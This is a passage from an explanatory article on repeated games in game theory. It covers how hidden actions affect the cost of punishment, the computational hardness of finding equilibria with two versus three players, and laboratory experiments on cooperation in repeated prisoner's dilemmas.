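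The loss in the repeated game comes from punishing both partners at once. If only one player's effort is hidden, as with an employee whose employer pays a wage, the employer can gain what the employee loses, so punishment wastes little. Radner and colleagues note that patient players can then get arbitrarily close to an efficient outcome. The same is often possible when both players' actions are hidden, provided the signals help show who deviated.

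### Finding equilibria of repeated games

Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in a two-player game played once. Repetition makes the problem easier. If the players are patient, a linear program gives the highest total they can sustain. It chooses how often to play each outcome to maximise the average total while giving each player at least their minimax value. With two players, linear programs also give the minimax values.

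In the game that Conitzer and Sandholm built from a logical formula, the single round has a good equilibrium only if some assignment satisfies the formula. In the repeated game, both players can choose the same literal in every round and get 1 each. Each threatens to answer any deviation by playing the fallback forever, which gives both players 0. A deviation gains at most 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter it, whether or not the formula can be satisfied.

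Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used the folk theorem to find equilibria quickly in any repeated two-player game in which players care about their long-run average payoff. The resulting strategies also have short descriptions.

This advantage disappears with three or more players. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved that finding even one equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once, for which no fast algorithm is known. One obstacle is that the minimax value is NP-hard to compute, because two players trying to hold down a third player's payoff have to coordinate their random choices without a common signal.

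The proof adds a *kibitzer*, an onlooker who comments on the play, to an ordinary two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the players and an action. That player pays the kibitzer whatever the player would have gained by switching to that action, or receives from the kibitzer whatever the switch would have lost. There are no other payoffs. Whenever the two players are not at an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer can earn money by naming a better action. The payments sum to zero and everyone can secure 0, so nobody comes out ahead in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The two players must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game, so finding an equilibrium of the repeated game requires finding one of the original game.

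The result applies even to approximate equilibria, and it assumes that a deviating player may use any strategy, however much computation it takes. The timing of moves also matters. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2009) gives a fast algorithm for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players when they move in turn instead of at the same time.

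### Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after every round decided whether the game continued, and subjects knew the probability of continuing. They played at least seven such games, usually with changing partners.

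| Share of subjects who cooperated in the first round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The discount-factor threshold therefore matters, and it matters more as subjects gain experience. But even above it, only about half of the subjects cooperated. Earlier experiments found only a weak effect of repetition, which Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute to subjects in those experiments having played just one game.

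When cooperation can be an equilibrium, the choice between grim trigger and permanent defection resembles the stag hunt, because grim trigger is better only if the other player is likely enough to use it too. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player has to be certain that the other will use grim trigger at a discount factor of 0.5, 50% sure at 0.6 and 20% sure at 0.75. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the required probability is below 50%. In the fifteenth game, 63% of subjects cooperated when cooperation was risk-dominant and 20% when it was not.

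The threshold still matters below 50%. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, reports an experiment that varied the reward for mutual cooperation. Mutual defection paid 25 points, a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator got 12. The table shows the games with a continuation probability of 0.75. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all of them.

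| Points each if both cooperate | How sure a player must be that the other uses grim trigger | Estimated share who always defected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81% | 66% |
| 40 | 27% | 11% |
| 48 | 16% | 0% |

*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) is a newer experiment with the same three rewards and continuation probability. In it, 394 students each played 25 repeated games and chose among ten complete strategies. The researchers also asked for the students' guesses and tested their reasoning, to study how beliefs and cognitive ability relate to the strategies people choose.

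Across the experiments in the survey, three strategies accounted for most behaviour: always defecting, grim trigger and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Subjects' experience with earlier partners affected which strategy they used. Those whose previous partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to start that way with the next one, and subjects were also more likely to cooperate after a game that happened to last long. Altruism, measured by how much subjects gave away in a separate task, did not predict who cooperated when cooperation could be an equilibrium. Most said they cooperated to earn more in the long run.

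Players rarely took turns. There were some signs of turn-taking in two experiments where the payoffs allowed players to sustain it but not mutual cooperation, though cooperation quickly fell to a low level in one of them.

Many subjects also cooperated when they saw only an unreliable signal of what their partner had done. Their strategies became more forgiving, which fits the large losses grim trigger causes when there are false alarms. Some waited for two or three bad signals in a row before punishing, and others returned to cooperation after a while. Relatively complex strategies like these that begin with cooperation accounted for 51% of all behaviour with unreliable signals, compared with 15% when subjects could see each other's choices. In an experiment based on a partnership like that of Radner and colleagues, many pairs began by cooperating, but far fewer still did so in the last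 round, probably because failed projects had set off punishments.
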